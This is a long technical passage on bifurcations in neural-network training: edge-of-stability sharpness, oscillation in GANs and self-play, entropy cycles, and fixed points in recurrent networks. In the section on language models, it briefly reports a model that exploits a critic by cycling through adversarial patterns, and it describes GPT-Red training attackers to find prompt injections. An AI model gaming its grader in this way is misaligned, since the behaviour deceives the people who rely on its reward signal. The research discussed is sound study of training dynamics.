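Nobody knows why sharpness rises in realistic networks. Gan lists the mechanism as unresolved, and Damian and colleagues take $\alpha$ as given in their equations. Proofs exist for much simpler systems. Song and Yun give one for a two-layer linear network with a single training example, and *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) gives one for a tiny classifier with suitably chosen starting weights.

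In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), Lee and Lee trained small image classifiers with ten optimizers, which are rules for turning gradients into steps. After they rescaled the learning rates to make the optimizers comparable, the sharpness curves almost coincided until each optimizer reached its own limit, so the cause of the rise must lie mainly in the network and its task. The sharpness also fell before it rose, and at the lowest learning rates it had not risen above its starting value after 200,000 steps. According to *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025), larger datasets, deeper networks and larger batches make sharpness rise more.

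Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, offers what looks like a full explanation. If a step has length $|d|$ and the loss has an average curvature $r$ along it, the loss changes by exactly

$$-\frac{|d|^2}{2}\left(\frac{2}{\eta} - r\right)$$

The loss can fall only by a finite amount, so if the squared step lengths add up to infinity, the average of $r$, weighted by those squared lengths, has to approach $2/\eta$. That condition can fail. On a parabola with $\eta\lambda = 0.5$, the steps shrink to zero, their squares have a finite sum, and the average curvature is $\lambda$, a quarter of $2/\eta$. The identity gives the average curvature for a network that keeps moving, but it doesn't explain why a network keeps moving instead of settling in a flat region.

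### Across and along the set of minima

The double well has isolated minima, but a large network's minima typically form a continuous surface. Gan's framework, published in June 2026, splits the motion near this surface into two parts. The network goes through a flip bifurcation in the sharpest direction, across the surface, and starts to alternate. It also drifts along the surface toward lower sharpness, at a speed proportional to the square of the size of the swing. Gan proves that gradient descent with $\eta$ exactly at the limit converges to a minimum if it starts close enough, the onset is soft, and the sharpness is not level along the surface.

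Whether the onset is soft depends on the sign of a number called the first Lyapunov coefficient. For a single weight, it has the same sign as

$$3\,(L''')^2 - L''\,L''''$$

evaluated at the minimum, where the primes count derivatives. A positive value means soft onset. The double well gives 96 and the loss with steepening walls gives $-6$, in agreement with the behavior above.

The evidence that onset is soft in real networks is encouraging but limited. In *Product-Stability*, Gan (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers to tell apart two classes of small photographs, using 5,000 images and two learning rates. The many-weight version of the coefficient was clearly positive while the sharpness hovered around the limit. Gan also proves that the coefficient is positive for the two-class form of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. For plain squared loss it is exactly zero,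 but extra depth makes it positive. Under weight decay, by contrast, extra depth made the onset hard. Litman proves that onset is soft in two-layer linear networks. Gan acknowledges that no theory explains why the coefficient should be positive in practice. Still, many networks train at the limit without blowing up, which would be hard to explain if hard onset were common.

### More than one mode

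Gan's proof assumes that one curvature is larger than all the others. In November 2026 Farid published measurements that conflict with this assumption. He trained a very small one-block transformer on artificial sequences, using the full training set at every step and 56 learning rates from 0.02 to 4. For 26 of the runs that trained successfully, he computed the six largest curvatures at successive steps. Between two and six of them were above $2/\eta$, with a median of four, and the largest exceeded $2/\eta$ by 5 to 14 percent. Since he computed only six, the true number above $2/\eta$ may sometimes be higher.

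In every run, the curvature along the actual step was still within 0.2 percent of $2/\eta$ on average, as Litman's identity requires. The sharpest directions at successive steps were almost at right angles, so the leading modes kept changing order. Farid concludes that neither the one-direction reduction nor the pair of equations above describes this regime.

The flip is still visible. At learning rates below 0.05, the loss alternated almost perfectly from step to step once Farid had removed its slow downward trend. Above 1, the alternation was much less regular. There was also no single learning rate at which training began to fail. For one choice of starting weights and data, a run at 1.68 diverged while another at 2.47 trained. The formula $2/\eta$ therefore gives the first threshold well, but not the learning rate at which training breaks down.

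Most of the earlier evidence for a single mode comes from a setting where only one mode is possible. Song and Yun found that runs from different starting weights settle onto the same one-variable bifurcation diagram, but their proofs and main experiments use one training example. With one example and one output, the loss has only one nonzero curvature at a minimum. They also report that runs settle onto a shared diagram on real data, so a one-mode description may work for some networks and not others.

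### Predicting a late instability

Because the sharpness rises gradually, training crosses the limit while the control parameter is still moving, and this delays the visible instability. Itin tested the delay in a small network trained on 2,000 images of clothing. He changed the learning rate so that $\eta\lambda$ rose through the limit at a controlled speed, and he ran a second copy of the network displaced slightly along the sharpest direction. (His optimizer used momentum, meaning that it averaged recent gradients, which raises the limit from 2 to 38.)

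The gap between the copies shrinks below the limit and grows above it. A gap that has shrunk a millionfold takes time to grow back, so the instability appears later in sweeps that begin farther below the limit. At one sweep speed, the gap returned to its starting size at 1.115 times the limit in sweeps that began at 0.1 of the limit, and at 1.020 times the limit in sweeps that began at 0.9. Across 81 sweeps, a linear calculation with no fitted constants gave the correct step every time, apart from three runs that Itin excluded. Random noise removed this dependence on the starting point, as the theory predicts.

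This is an unusually precise success, but the calculation used curvatures measured during the sweep, so it cannot predict when an ordinary run will reach the limit. That would require a theory of sharpening. In ordinary training of a larger image network, faster sharpening did come with a larger overshoot, but the overshoot exceeded the theory's prediction for reasons Itin has not identified.

### Language models

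In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the limit in language models with up to 787 million weights. Because such models train on random batches with an optimizer that rescales each weight's step, comparing the sharpness with $2/\eta$ is not enough. The researchers therefore took snapshots during training, replaced the loss around each one with its quadratic approximation, and simulated further training at slightly different learning rates. In one example, the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual rate but diverged at 1.2 times. For most snapshots, the simulation similarly switched from stable to divergent near the actual rate.

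The edge of stability disappeared when the learning rate had decayed far enough or when the batches were too small. Reversing the cause therefore reverses the effect, although a test for hysteresis would have to locate the switch both as the step size rises and as it falls. The weights don't return to where they were, because the oscillation has moved the network toward flatter regions, so training is path-dependent even if the onset is soft.

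Cai and colleagues also found that the loss always curved downward in some directions, and they had to remove these directions before the simulation made sense. A point with downward curvature is not a minimum, so for language models the limit $2/\eta$ still applies, but describing training as a resting state that loses its stability is only approximate.

Sharpening itself also occurs at a larger scale. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports it for OLMo-2 7B, an openly released language model with seven billion weights. The model's estimated sharpness fell early in pretraining, then rose through the rest of pretraining and the shorter training stage that followed.

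### Does the model do anything different?

This is a strong case by the standard of the footbridge. The control parameter varies smoothly, anyone can compute the threshold from the learning rate and the curvature, and researchers have measured the main parts of the mechanism. But the order parameter is the size of a swing in the weights. Crossing the threshold changes the stability of training, and a user of the finished model might not notice any difference.

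The drift along the surface of minima could affect behavior, because all the networks on that surface fit the training data equally well but may answer new questions differently. Hofmann shows in solvable models that the step size influences which solution training selects. In his simplest example, though, two weights have to multiply to a fixed number, and the oscillation only makes them more equal. Their product, which is all the model computes, is the same. In realistic networks, low sharpness is known to correlate with better accuracy on new examples, but that doesn't show that crossing the limit causes the improvement.

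Itin looked for a link between spikes in the loss and grokking, the late jump in accuracy, in networks learning modular addition. If the spikes caused the jump, damping them should delay it. Two methods cut the largest spike in a typical run to about a quarter of its size without significantly delaying the jump. With only three runs per method, this result can at most rule out a large effect.

The clearest change in behavior is that training fails. Itin also trained a 32-layer image network at two and four times the threshold learning rate, at which its starting sharpness would be at the limit. All ten runs failed, five by diverging and five by ending up with nearly the same answer for every image. At half the threshold, all five runs trained normally, but he tested no rates in between, so the failures may begin well above the threshold. Methods that shortened the large early steps prevented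 failure in all 40 runs at the same two learning rates.

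## Networks trained against each other: where oscillation can sustain itself

When the learning rate is too high, weights jump back and forth across a minimum. The Millennium Bridge's deck instead moved smoothly through each cycle, and the threshold at which it began to oscillate was a Hopf bifurcation. If the steps are small, training a network on a single loss cannot produce a Hopf bifurcation, but training two networks against each other can.

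### Why a single loss rules out a Hopf bifurcation

With very small steps, gradient descent follows $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L$. Near a minimum, a small displacement $u$ then obeys

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -Hu$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the effect of weight $j$ on the slope along weight $i$. It equals the effect of weight $i$ on the slope along weight $j$, because the order of differentiation makes no difference. So $H$ is symmetric, and a symmetric matrix of real numbers has only real eigenvalues. A Hopf bifurcation needs a complex pair. As Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, put it, rotation does not appear around a minimum of a single objective.

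Cycles far from a minimum are impossible too. The loss falls at the rate $|\nabla L|^2$ while the weights move, so they can't return to an earlier position, where the loss was higher.

Many optimizers also rescale the step for each weight. If the rescaling is a fixed positive matrix $P$, the motion becomes $du/dt = -PHu$. The product $PH$ is usually not symmetric, but its eigenvalues are still real because they equal those of the symmetric matrix $P^{1/2}HP^{1/2}$.

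The argument does not cover Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, which keeps changing its rescaling during training. *The Dynamics of RMSProp Beyond the Stability Threshold* (2026) studies a close relative of Adam and finds that once the weights alternate between two points, a complex pair of eigenvalues can cross the stability limit. This second instability, which comes after the flip, suggests a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, the version of a Hopf bifurcation for systems that move in steps.

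Momentum looks like a better candidate, because it gives the weights inertia, and a ball in a bowl does swing. On a parabola of curvature $\lambda$, with momentum $m$ between 0 and 1, the update is

$$u_{t+1} = u_t - \eta\lambda u_t + m\,(u_t - u_{t-1})$$

Substituting $u_t = z^t$ gives $z^2 - (1 + m - \eta\lambda)z + m = 0$. The two solutions multiply to $m$. If they are a complex pair, each has size $\sqrt{m}$, which is below 1, so the swings always die out. Only a real solution can reach the limit, and setting $z = -1$ gives

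$$\eta\lambda = 2(1 + m)$$

This is again a flip. For $m = 0.9$ the limit is 3.8, and the pair becomes real just before it, at about 3.797. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the same threshold with the gradient multiplied by $1 - m$, which turns 3.8 into 38, the limit in Itin's experiment. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), the sharpness of real networks trained with momentum rose to the value corresponding to this limit and leveled off there.

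### Two networks with one parameter each

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks with opposed objectives. The generator is trained to produce artificial samples, such as images, that the discriminator scores as real, and the discriminator is trained to tell them from real samples.

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduce this to one parameter each. The real data consist of a single number, 0. The generator always outputs $\theta$, and the discriminator gives any number $x$ the score $\psi x$. Apart from a constant, the objective is $f(\theta\psi)$, which the generator lowers and the discriminator raises. Let $c$ be the slope of $f$ at zero, which is 0.5 for the standard logistic loss. Near the equilibrium, $\theta = \psi = 0$, small steps give

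$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -c\,\psi, \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = c\,\theta$$

The two cross-effects have opposite signs because one network descends the function that the other climbs. The matrix is therefore no longer symmetric, and its eigenvalues, $\pm ci$, are purely imaginary. When the generator's output is above 0, the discriminator's slope rises and pushes the output back down. By the time the output reaches 0, the slope is at its steepest and carries it past. The same thing then happens in reverse below 0.

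Mescheder and colleagues add a penalty of $\tfrac{g}{2}\psi^2$ to the discriminator's loss, which changes the eigenvalues to

$$-\frac{g}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{g^2}{4} - c^2}$$

For $g$ below $2c$ this is still a complex pair, now with a negative real part. In actual training both networks take steps of some size $h$. If they move simultaneously, each step multiplies the size of the oscillation by

$$\sqrt{1 - hg + h^2c^2}$$

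so the equilibrium is stable only if $g > hc^2$. With $h = 0.1$ and $c = 0.5$, the threshold is $g = 0.025$, far below the value of 1 at which the circling stops altogether. One turn takes about 126 steps, and near the equilibrium its size changes as follows:

| Penalty $g$ | Change in size per turn |
|---|---|
| 0 | grows by 17% |
| 0.01 | grows by 10% |
| 0.025 | none |
| 0.10 | shrinks by 38% |
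| 1 | no turns, only decay |

### Where the energy comes from

As with the bridge, oscillation grows when supply exceeds damping. Here the penalty is the damping and $hc^2$ is the supply. The supply arises because, in a simultaneous update, each network responds to where the other was before the step. On a circular path, a straight step along the tangent always lands slightly outside the circle, and these small errors add up.

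One can check this by letting the discriminator move second, using the generator's new position. Mescheder and colleagues show that without a penalty, the eigenvalues then have a size of exactly 1 provided that $hc$ is at most 2, so a small oscillation neither grows nor fades, even though the objectives are as opposed as before.

With infinitely small steps and no penalty, the pair is exactly at the stability limit, yet this isn't a textbook Hopf bifurcation. The exact equation of motion gives

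$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\theta^2 + \psi^2\right) = -2g\,\psi^2$$

At $g = 0$ the distance from the equilibrium never changes, so there is a closed orbit of every size, as with a frictionless pendulum, and the size depends only on the starting point. For any positive $g$ all trajectories spiral inward, and for negative $g$ they spiral outward. In a textbook case, a cubic term would instead select one orbit of a definite size on one side of the threshold.

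Simultaneous steps without a penalty don't produce a lasting cycle either. Mescheder and colleagues prove that the distance from the equilibrium grows at every step, whatever the learning rate.

### When growth settles into a cycle

An oscillation can last only if something stops its growth at larger sizes. In *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems*, Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2020) construct two small games, one with a soft onset and one with a hard onset. Each player controls one number, and the control parameter is the strength of the coupling between the players. The first game is trained with a method that looks one step ahead. Its onset is soft because a stable cycle grows from zero as the coupling weakens past a threshold. The second game reverses the signs of the players' own terms and uses ordinary simultaneous steps, and its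 onset is hard. The researchers' formula puts both thresholds at a coupling of about 143, but the runs switched near 165 in the first game and 135 in the second. They attribute such gaps to the formula's approximation of discrete steps.

Grimmer and colleagues also report a soft Hopf bifurcation in a GAN with two parameters, at a penalty of 0.269, but this result appears to contain a sign error. The real data are $+1$ and $-1$ in equal shares, and data spread out like this damp the oscillation even without a penalty. Linearizing the objective as printed, with no penalty, gives eigenvalues of $-0.25 \pm 0.43i$, which matches the formula of Mescheder and colleagues for noisy data. The equilibrium is therefore already stable, including at the step size of 0.2 that Grimmer and colleagues use. Changing $-0.25$ to $+0.25$ reproduces their threshold. In their larger demonstration, a one-layer GAN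 trained on 50,000 small photographs stopped cycling at a penalty between 0.4 and 0.6. That demonstration starts from the same objective, so it needs an independent check.

Berard and colleagues measured the eigenvalues in more realistic GANs, trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. Many had large imaginary parts, so these networks do rotate during training. But at most of the end points, all the computed eigenvalues were on the stable side, which means the networks were spiraling inward. The generator usually ended at a point that was not a minimum of its own loss, and only its interaction with the discriminator kept it there.

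Mescheder and colleagues trained image generators at resolutions of up to 1024 by 1024 pixels using a simple penalty on the discriminator. Without the penalty, training quickly failed through mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image. The penalty's success therefore does not show that a Hopf bifurcation caused the failure.

### Cycles in self-play

In self-play, a system trains against copies of itself. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains why this can go in circles. Self-play works only if an agent that beats the latest version also beats all earlier ones, which isn't true in rock-paper-scissors.

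The evidence from complex games is mixed. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained a large league of agents against one another. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) analyzed 888 of its strategies and found cyclic relations midway through training and fewer late in training. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), language models wrote programs that fight for control of a simulated computer. There were 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors triplets when each new program had to beat the champions of ten earlier rounds instead of one.

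These studies compare saved strategies and count triplets in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Such triplets make cycling possible, but they aren't evidence that training returned to an earlier strategy. The number of past opponents is a usable control parameter, and training against more of them seems to act like damping.

### Which language models train this way?

Updating a model and its grader in turn is not enough to create a Hopf bifurcation. Take one number for each, with rates of decay $a$ and $b$ and cross-effects $p$ and $q$. The eigenvalues are complex only if

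$$4pq < -(a - b)^2$$

The cross-effects must therefore have opposite signs and be strong enough. A grader that lowers its score for whatever the model has just learned to exploit could meet this condition, but one that becomes more generous as the model improves would not.

Some current methods clearly train networks against each other. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), a student model learns to imitate a stronger one while a discriminator learns to tell their answers apart, and the discriminator's score is the student's reward. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) writes this as a game in which one side maximizes what the other minimizes. The opposition is less clear in *MetaRubric* (2026), where the grading rubric stays fixed during each stage of training and then shifts weight toward the criteria that the model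 fails most often.

The closest report of cycling comes from *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), which trains a model against a critic that compares its answers with an expert's. The model appeared to exploit the critic's forgetfulness by "cycling through adversarial patterns" that temporarily fooled the critic. This is an interpretation of the model's behavior, and establishing a stable cycle would require repeated measurements of the same patterns.

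Other systems show no such oscillation. *Cooper* (2025) updates a model and its reward model together, and the reward model's accuracy on a fixed test stayed near 89.7%, fluctuating by less than half a percentage point. This rules out large swings in the reward model's overall accuracy, but smaller cycles in what it rewards could still occur.

The largest example is OpenAI's GPT-Red, a model trained to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in content such as web pages that hijack an AI system. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained attackers and defenders simultaneously. The attackers' success rate repeatedly dipped as the defenders adapted, then recovered as new attacks emerged, which could look like an oscillation on a graph. However, when the researchers tested saved versions against each other, later attackers were almost always better against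 every defender, old or new. In a closed cycle, they would have lost their advantage over some earlier defenders. With only one defender, training often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks instead.

A model that supplies its own reward can fail in another way. *Co-RL* (2026) examined a method that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. When the majority was wrong, training reinforced the error until performance collapsed. This is positive feedback, which produces runaway change in one direction and does not require complex eigenvalues.

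Theory gives more reason to expect cycles than these experiments do. Several methods treat training on human preferences as a game that a model plays against itself. According to *COMAL* (2024), some of these methods converge only when the model's versions are averaged over training, while the latest version diverges. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise reports that the latest version tends to oscillate around the equilibrium. A developer who releases the latest version therefore doesn't benefit from the average converging. These results are about idealized games, however, and developers routinely add measures to damp oscillation. For example, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stores old examples for the discriminator, gives it extra updates and limits the size of the rewards.

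### A measured cycle without an opponent

The clearest recurring oscillation in language-model training involves only one network. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained models with one to seven billion weights to act as agents, for example by shopping on a simulated website. The entropy of the models' outputs, a measure of how varied their choices are, fell at first, then repeatedly rose sharply and subsided.

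Their explanation is a feedback loop. As the model settles on a narrow set of behaviors, its correct and incorrect attempts become similar internally. Training that suppresses the incorrect attempts then also suppresses the correct ones, so the model's choices become more varied. Because the new attempts are less alike, training suppresses the correct ones less, and the model settles again.

This is consistent with the argument about a single loss. Exact small steps on the expected reward would rule out a cycle, but these runs estimate each step from a few sampled attempts and score each attempt relative to the others in its group. Both the sampling and the scoring change as the model changes. Li and colleagues do not identify which departure from the ideal case matters.

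Repeated sentences and invented product details became more common during the eruptions and often persisted after the entropy had fallen, which is an example of path dependence. The reward of one model with a billion weights collapsed to zero. Li and colleagues added a second loss that pushes apart the internal representations of correct and incorrect attempts. With this loss, the same model reached a success rate of about 80%, and the eruptions became milder across their experiments.

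The weight of that second loss is a natural control parameter. Slowly raising the weight until the eruptions stop, then lowering it again, would show whether there is a sharp threshold and whether the cycle returns at the same value. Li and colleagues varied the weight to compare final performance, and their analysis does not derive a threshold. The oscillation has therefore been measured, but a Hopf bifurcation is only one possible explanation for it.

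## Recurrent networks: bifurcations inside the trained system

Training two networks against each other can make their weights oscillate. A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, so its activity can oscillate or settle into one of several resting states even when its weights are fixed. The running network is therefore a dynamical system too, separate from the training that produced it.

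The two systems are easy to confuse because the weights appear in both. In training, the weights are the state, and quantities such as the learning rate are the control parameters. In the running network, the activity of the units is the state, and the weights are the parameters.

A network with a single unit is enough to see the difference. Let $x$ be its activity and $w$ the weight through which it feeds back:

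$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \tanh(wx)$$

Near zero, $\tanh(wx)$ is almost equal to $wx$, so small activity changes at the rate $w - 1$. If $w$ is below 1, the activity fades. If $w$ is above 1, rest is unstable and there are two stable states, which for $w = 1.1$ are at $x = \pm 0.50$. This is a pitchfork bifurcation with soft onset. A brief input can push the unit into either state, and the feedback then keeps it there, so the unit can store one bit. If training raises $w$ from 0.9 to 1.1, the training itself may pass $w = 1$ smoothly, even though the network gains the ability to store a bit.

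### Learning time as a control parameter

Training a larger network changes all of its many weights at once, so there is no single parameter to vary. Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025) found a way around this in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*. A Hopfield network stores a pattern as a stable state, so activity that starts near the pattern moves to that state and stays there. Their network had 81 units and 3,240 separate weights. As the input cycled through six random patterns, the network learned by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens the connection between units that are active together.

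Taken as a whole, this learning system has no bifurcations. Its state includes both the activity and the weights, and its parameters, such as the strength of the input, never change. Essex and colleagues therefore stop the learning at some time $t$, freeze the weights, remove the input and let the activity run on a separate clock, $t'$:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt'} = -x_i + g\sum_j F(\omega_{ij}(t))\,F(x_j)$$

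Here $x_i$ is the activity of unit $i$, $\omega_{ij}$ is the weight between units $i$ and $j$, $F$ is an S-shaped function and $g$ sets the strength of the feedback. In this frozen network, $t$ is a constant. A slightly later $t$ gives a slightly different network, and we can hold $t$ at any value until the activity settles.

Learning time $t$ can therefore serve as a control parameter for the frozen network, though not for the training process itself. It is an unusual control parameter because a particular value of $t$ is meaningful only for one training run on one dataset.

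### Memories that appear and vanish

The network began with a single resting state, in which every unit was inactive. Essex and colleagues then followed its fixed points as $t$ increased:

| Learning time | Bifurcation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | pitchfork | rest becomes unstable; two stable states appear |
| 22.88 | two saddle-nodes | two stable states become four |
| 35.9 | four saddle-nodes | four become eight |
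| about 509 | two saddle-nodes | two stable states vanish |
| about 522 | two saddle-nodes | two new ones appear |
| 6,065 | two saddle-nodes | two vanish, one of them a stored pattern |

The saddle-nodes come in pairs because the equation stays the same if every activity changes sign. Each new stable state therefore has a mirror image, which may not match any pattern in the training data. Essex and colleagues see this as a possible origin of spurious memories.

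The last event in the table is catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of earlier learning when training moves to a new task. Training switched to a new set of patterns at $t = 6{,}000$, and 65 time units later an old memory met an unstable state and disappeared. Before the similar event near $t = 509$, the largest eigenvalue of each vanishing state rose toward zero, which is critical slowing down. Tests of the frozen network could have measured this at the time.

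But no one calculated these times in advance, and Essex and colleagues write that calculating them from the weights is generally impossible. The outcome also depends on the particular data. The network formed only five memories from the first six patterns, including one that blended two patterns. It formed six separate memories from another six patterns drawn at random in the same way.

A network of three units has only three weights, so the researchers could compute the entire boundary at which memories appear. During training, the weights crossed this boundary at about $t = 48$, and two stable states appeared. These vanished when the weights crossed back at 52, and a second pair appeared when the weights crossed out again at 79. Reversing the change in the weights reverses the effect here because the current weights alone determine which stable states exist. The second pair was in a different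 place from the first because the weights had crossed the boundary at a different point.

For the larger network, Essex and colleagues computed only one three-dimensional slice of a boundary. They infer that forgetting during training on a single set of patterns also comes from crossing back over the same boundaries. They have not shown this directly, but it is plausible because the weights zigzag and the boundaries seem to be close together.

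None of these events is a Hopf bifurcation, because the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ equals the weight from $j$ to $i$. This symmetry keeps the eigenvalues real, as the symmetry of second derivatives does for a single loss. Recurrent networks without this symmetry can oscillate. In *Recurrent neural chemical reaction networks trained to switch dynamical behaviours* (2026), a simulated chemical network learned to imitate a system that starts to oscillate when an outside parameter passes 2. The researchers trained it only at that value, yet it also reproduced the resting state below the threshold and the oscillation above it. Its own threshold was about 2.14, so an exact formula for the original system's threshold would have been 7% off for the trained network.

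### Why a bifurcation can disrupt training

Hebbian learning has no loss function, so the Hopfield network cannot show how a bifurcation affects a training curve. Kenji Doya argued in 1992 that bifurcations could make the loss of a recurrent network jump, but later experiments gave conflicting results. In *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023), Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues gave the first formal proof of a link, for networks built from ReLU functions.

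The simplest case is one unit with the rule $x_{t+1} = ax_t + 1$. For $a$ between 0 and 1, its activity settles at $1/(1-a)$, and the sensitivity of that value to $a$ is $1/(1-a)^2$. At $a = 0.9$, the activity settles at 10 and the sensitivity is 100. At $a = 0.99$, these numbers are 100 and 10,000. As $a$ approaches 1, the settled activity grows without limit, and so does any gradient that depends on it.

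Eisenmann and colleagues prove that the same happens in larger networks when a stable state or cycle disappears to infinity in this way. In another type of bifurcation, a stable state reaches the kink of a ReLU function and the gradient falls to zero instead, which can stall training rather than abruptly disrupt it.

They also trained a network with 272 parameters to reproduce the voltage of a rodent's brain cell. The loss jumped upward several times, and they traced one jump to a stable state that had gone to infinity. The network produced realistic voltage spikes just before that jump, but then its activity diverged and it could no longer produce them.

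A training method called generalized teacher forcing can prevent this type of bifurcation. At each step, it replaces part of the network's activity with values inferred from the data, which weakens the feedback. If the strength of the feedback is at most $r$, where $r > 1$, replacing a share larger than $1 - 1/r$ prevents the bifurcation. For $r = 2$, that means more than half. So one can compute a safe share without knowing where the bifurcation is.

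### A sudden drop without a bifurcation

Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025) show in *Ghost mechanism* that a long plateau followed by fast learning does not require a bifurcation. Near a saddle-node bifurcation, the activity $\kappa$ along the network's slowest direction follows

$$\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = r + \kappa^2$$

where $r$ is now the number that training adjusts. For negative $r$ there is one stable and one unstable resting state, and they meet and vanish at $r = 0$. For small positive $r$ there is no resting state, but the activity still slows down where the two used to be. This slow region is called a ghost. Activity that starts at $\kappa = 0$ lingers there and then shoots off after a time of $\pi/(2\sqrt{r})$.

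A network can use a ghost as a timer. Suppose its output should be 0 until time $T$ and 1 from then until $2T$, and the output switches when the activity shoots off. The best value of $r$ is then $r^* = \pi^2/(4T^2)$. If the loss is the length of time for which the output is wrong, it equals

$$\left|\,T - \frac{\pi}{2\sqrt{r}}\,\right|$$

as long as the output switches before $2T$. The slope of this loss has size $\pi/(4r^{3/2})$, which is 32 times steeper close to $r^*$ than at $10r^*$. Gradient descent that starts at $10r^*$ therefore moves slowly at first and then speeds up. It spends 83% of its steps getting to $5r^*$, and in that time the loss falls only from $0.68T$ to $0.55T$. The rest of the loss disappears in the last 17%.

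For $T = 100$ and a learning rate of $10^{-10}$, the same calculation gives about 1,535 steps to reach $r^*$. In the simulation by Dinc and colleagues, the loss dropped abruptly around step 1,500. Since $r$ was positive throughout, no resting state appeared or vanished, and the parameter only moved from a flat part of the loss to a steep one.

This model does have a sharp threshold for failure. If $r$ falls below $r^*/4$, the output never switches on within the trial, so the gradient is zero and learning stops. Gradient descent can overshoot from $r^*$ into this region if the learning rate is at least

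$$\eta_c = \frac{3\pi^4}{32\,T^5}$$

For $T = 100$ the critical learning rate is about $9 \times 10^{-10}$, and the simulations failed at the predicted value. Doubling the delay makes it 32 times smaller. Lowering the learning rate after the failure does not help, because the gradient is already zero.

Dinc and colleagues found the same behavior in networks of 100 units whose weights they restricted so that one variable could describe the activity. With a low learning rate, the loss dropped suddenly although the number of fixed points never changed. With a higher learning rate, the network went through a saddle-node bifurcation and got stuck. In another test, 48 of 100 networks got stuck. Making their outputs less confident restored a gradient and let them recover.

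Some sudden improvements do come with a bifurcation. When a less restricted network was trained to remember which of two cues it had received, its loss dropped twice. The first drop came with a bifurcation that created a stable state for each cue, and the second came with two ghosts that delayed the network's answer. The shape of a loss curve, like a plateau in reinforcement learning, is therefore weak evidence for either mechanism, and one has to examine the fixed points to tell which occurred.

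### When one task gains and another loses

In *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026) study what gradient descent does near a bifurcation. They use center-manifold reduction, which keeps only a system's few slow modes, to analyze how a network's activity responds to changes in its weights.

Consider a mode that evolves as $x_{t+1} = (1+\mu)x_t$. At the threshold, $\mu = 0$, the sensitivity of $x_t$ to $\mu$ is $t$ times the starting value, so after 1,000 steps it is 1,000 times that value. For a mode that shrinks by 10% per step, the sensitivity never exceeds 3.9 times the starting value. Near the threshold, a change in the weights therefore acts on the activity almost entirely through $\mu$. If $h$ is the activity over time and $\theta$ stands for the weights, then

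$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta} \approx \left(\frac{d\alpha}{d\mu} \otimes v\right)\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $v$ is the pattern of activity in the slow mode and $\alpha$ is its amplitude over time. The symbol $\otimes$ means that the response is this one pattern, scaled by $\alpha$ at each moment. Learning is concentrated in one direction, or in two if the bifurcation produces an oscillation, however many weights the network has.

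Hazelden and Shea-Brown tested this in networks with 32 units and 1,056 adjustable parameters. Close to the threshold, the effective number of directions was between 1.00 and 1.07 for four types of bifurcation, including the pitchfork, saddle-node and flip. It was 2.08 for the Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, which produces an oscillation. The predicted sensitivities were off by 0.7% to 8.4%. This is good evidence for the approximation, but they built a single, isolated bifurcation into each network, so the results don't show how often such isolated bifurcations occur in ordinary training.

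If a network is learning several tasks, they all have to share the same narrow channel. Let $a_m$ be the slope of task $m$'s loss along it, and let $a$ be the sum of these slopes over all tasks. The loss of task $m$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dL_m}{ds} \approx -c\,a_m\,a$$

where $s$ is training time and $c$ is a positive number. Suppose one task has a slope of 3 and another a slope of $-1$, so $a = 2$. The first loss falls at a rate of $6c$ while the second rises at $2c$. The total still falls, so someone watching only the total would miss the damage. Hazelden and Shea-Brown call this effect tunnel vision.

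One network had to settle at one of two fixed points from some starting positions and enter a cycle from others. Around step 8,800, the loss on the fixed-point task dropped suddenly while the loss on the cycle task rose. The network eventually learned both, so it had enough capacity for them. The formula usually gave the right sign for each change when one bifurcation was well separated from the others, though some predictions were far off. A modified optimizer that rescaled the three most sensitive directions removed the large swings in the loss, but rescaling only one did not.

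The theory predicts what gains and what loses at a bifurcation, but not when the bifurcation will occur, because applying the theory requires locating the bifurcation first. Learning that is concentrated in a few directions doesn't prove that there is a bifurcation either. Hazelden and Shea-Brown note that changes in slow regions can look similar, and ghosts are slow regions.

### Do transformers have long-run states?

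A standard transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, and then stops. A single pass therefore has no long-run state that could appear or vanish, so the bifurcations in this section, which require a loop, cannot occur within it. Training a transformer is still a dynamical system, so the stability limit on the learning rate applies.

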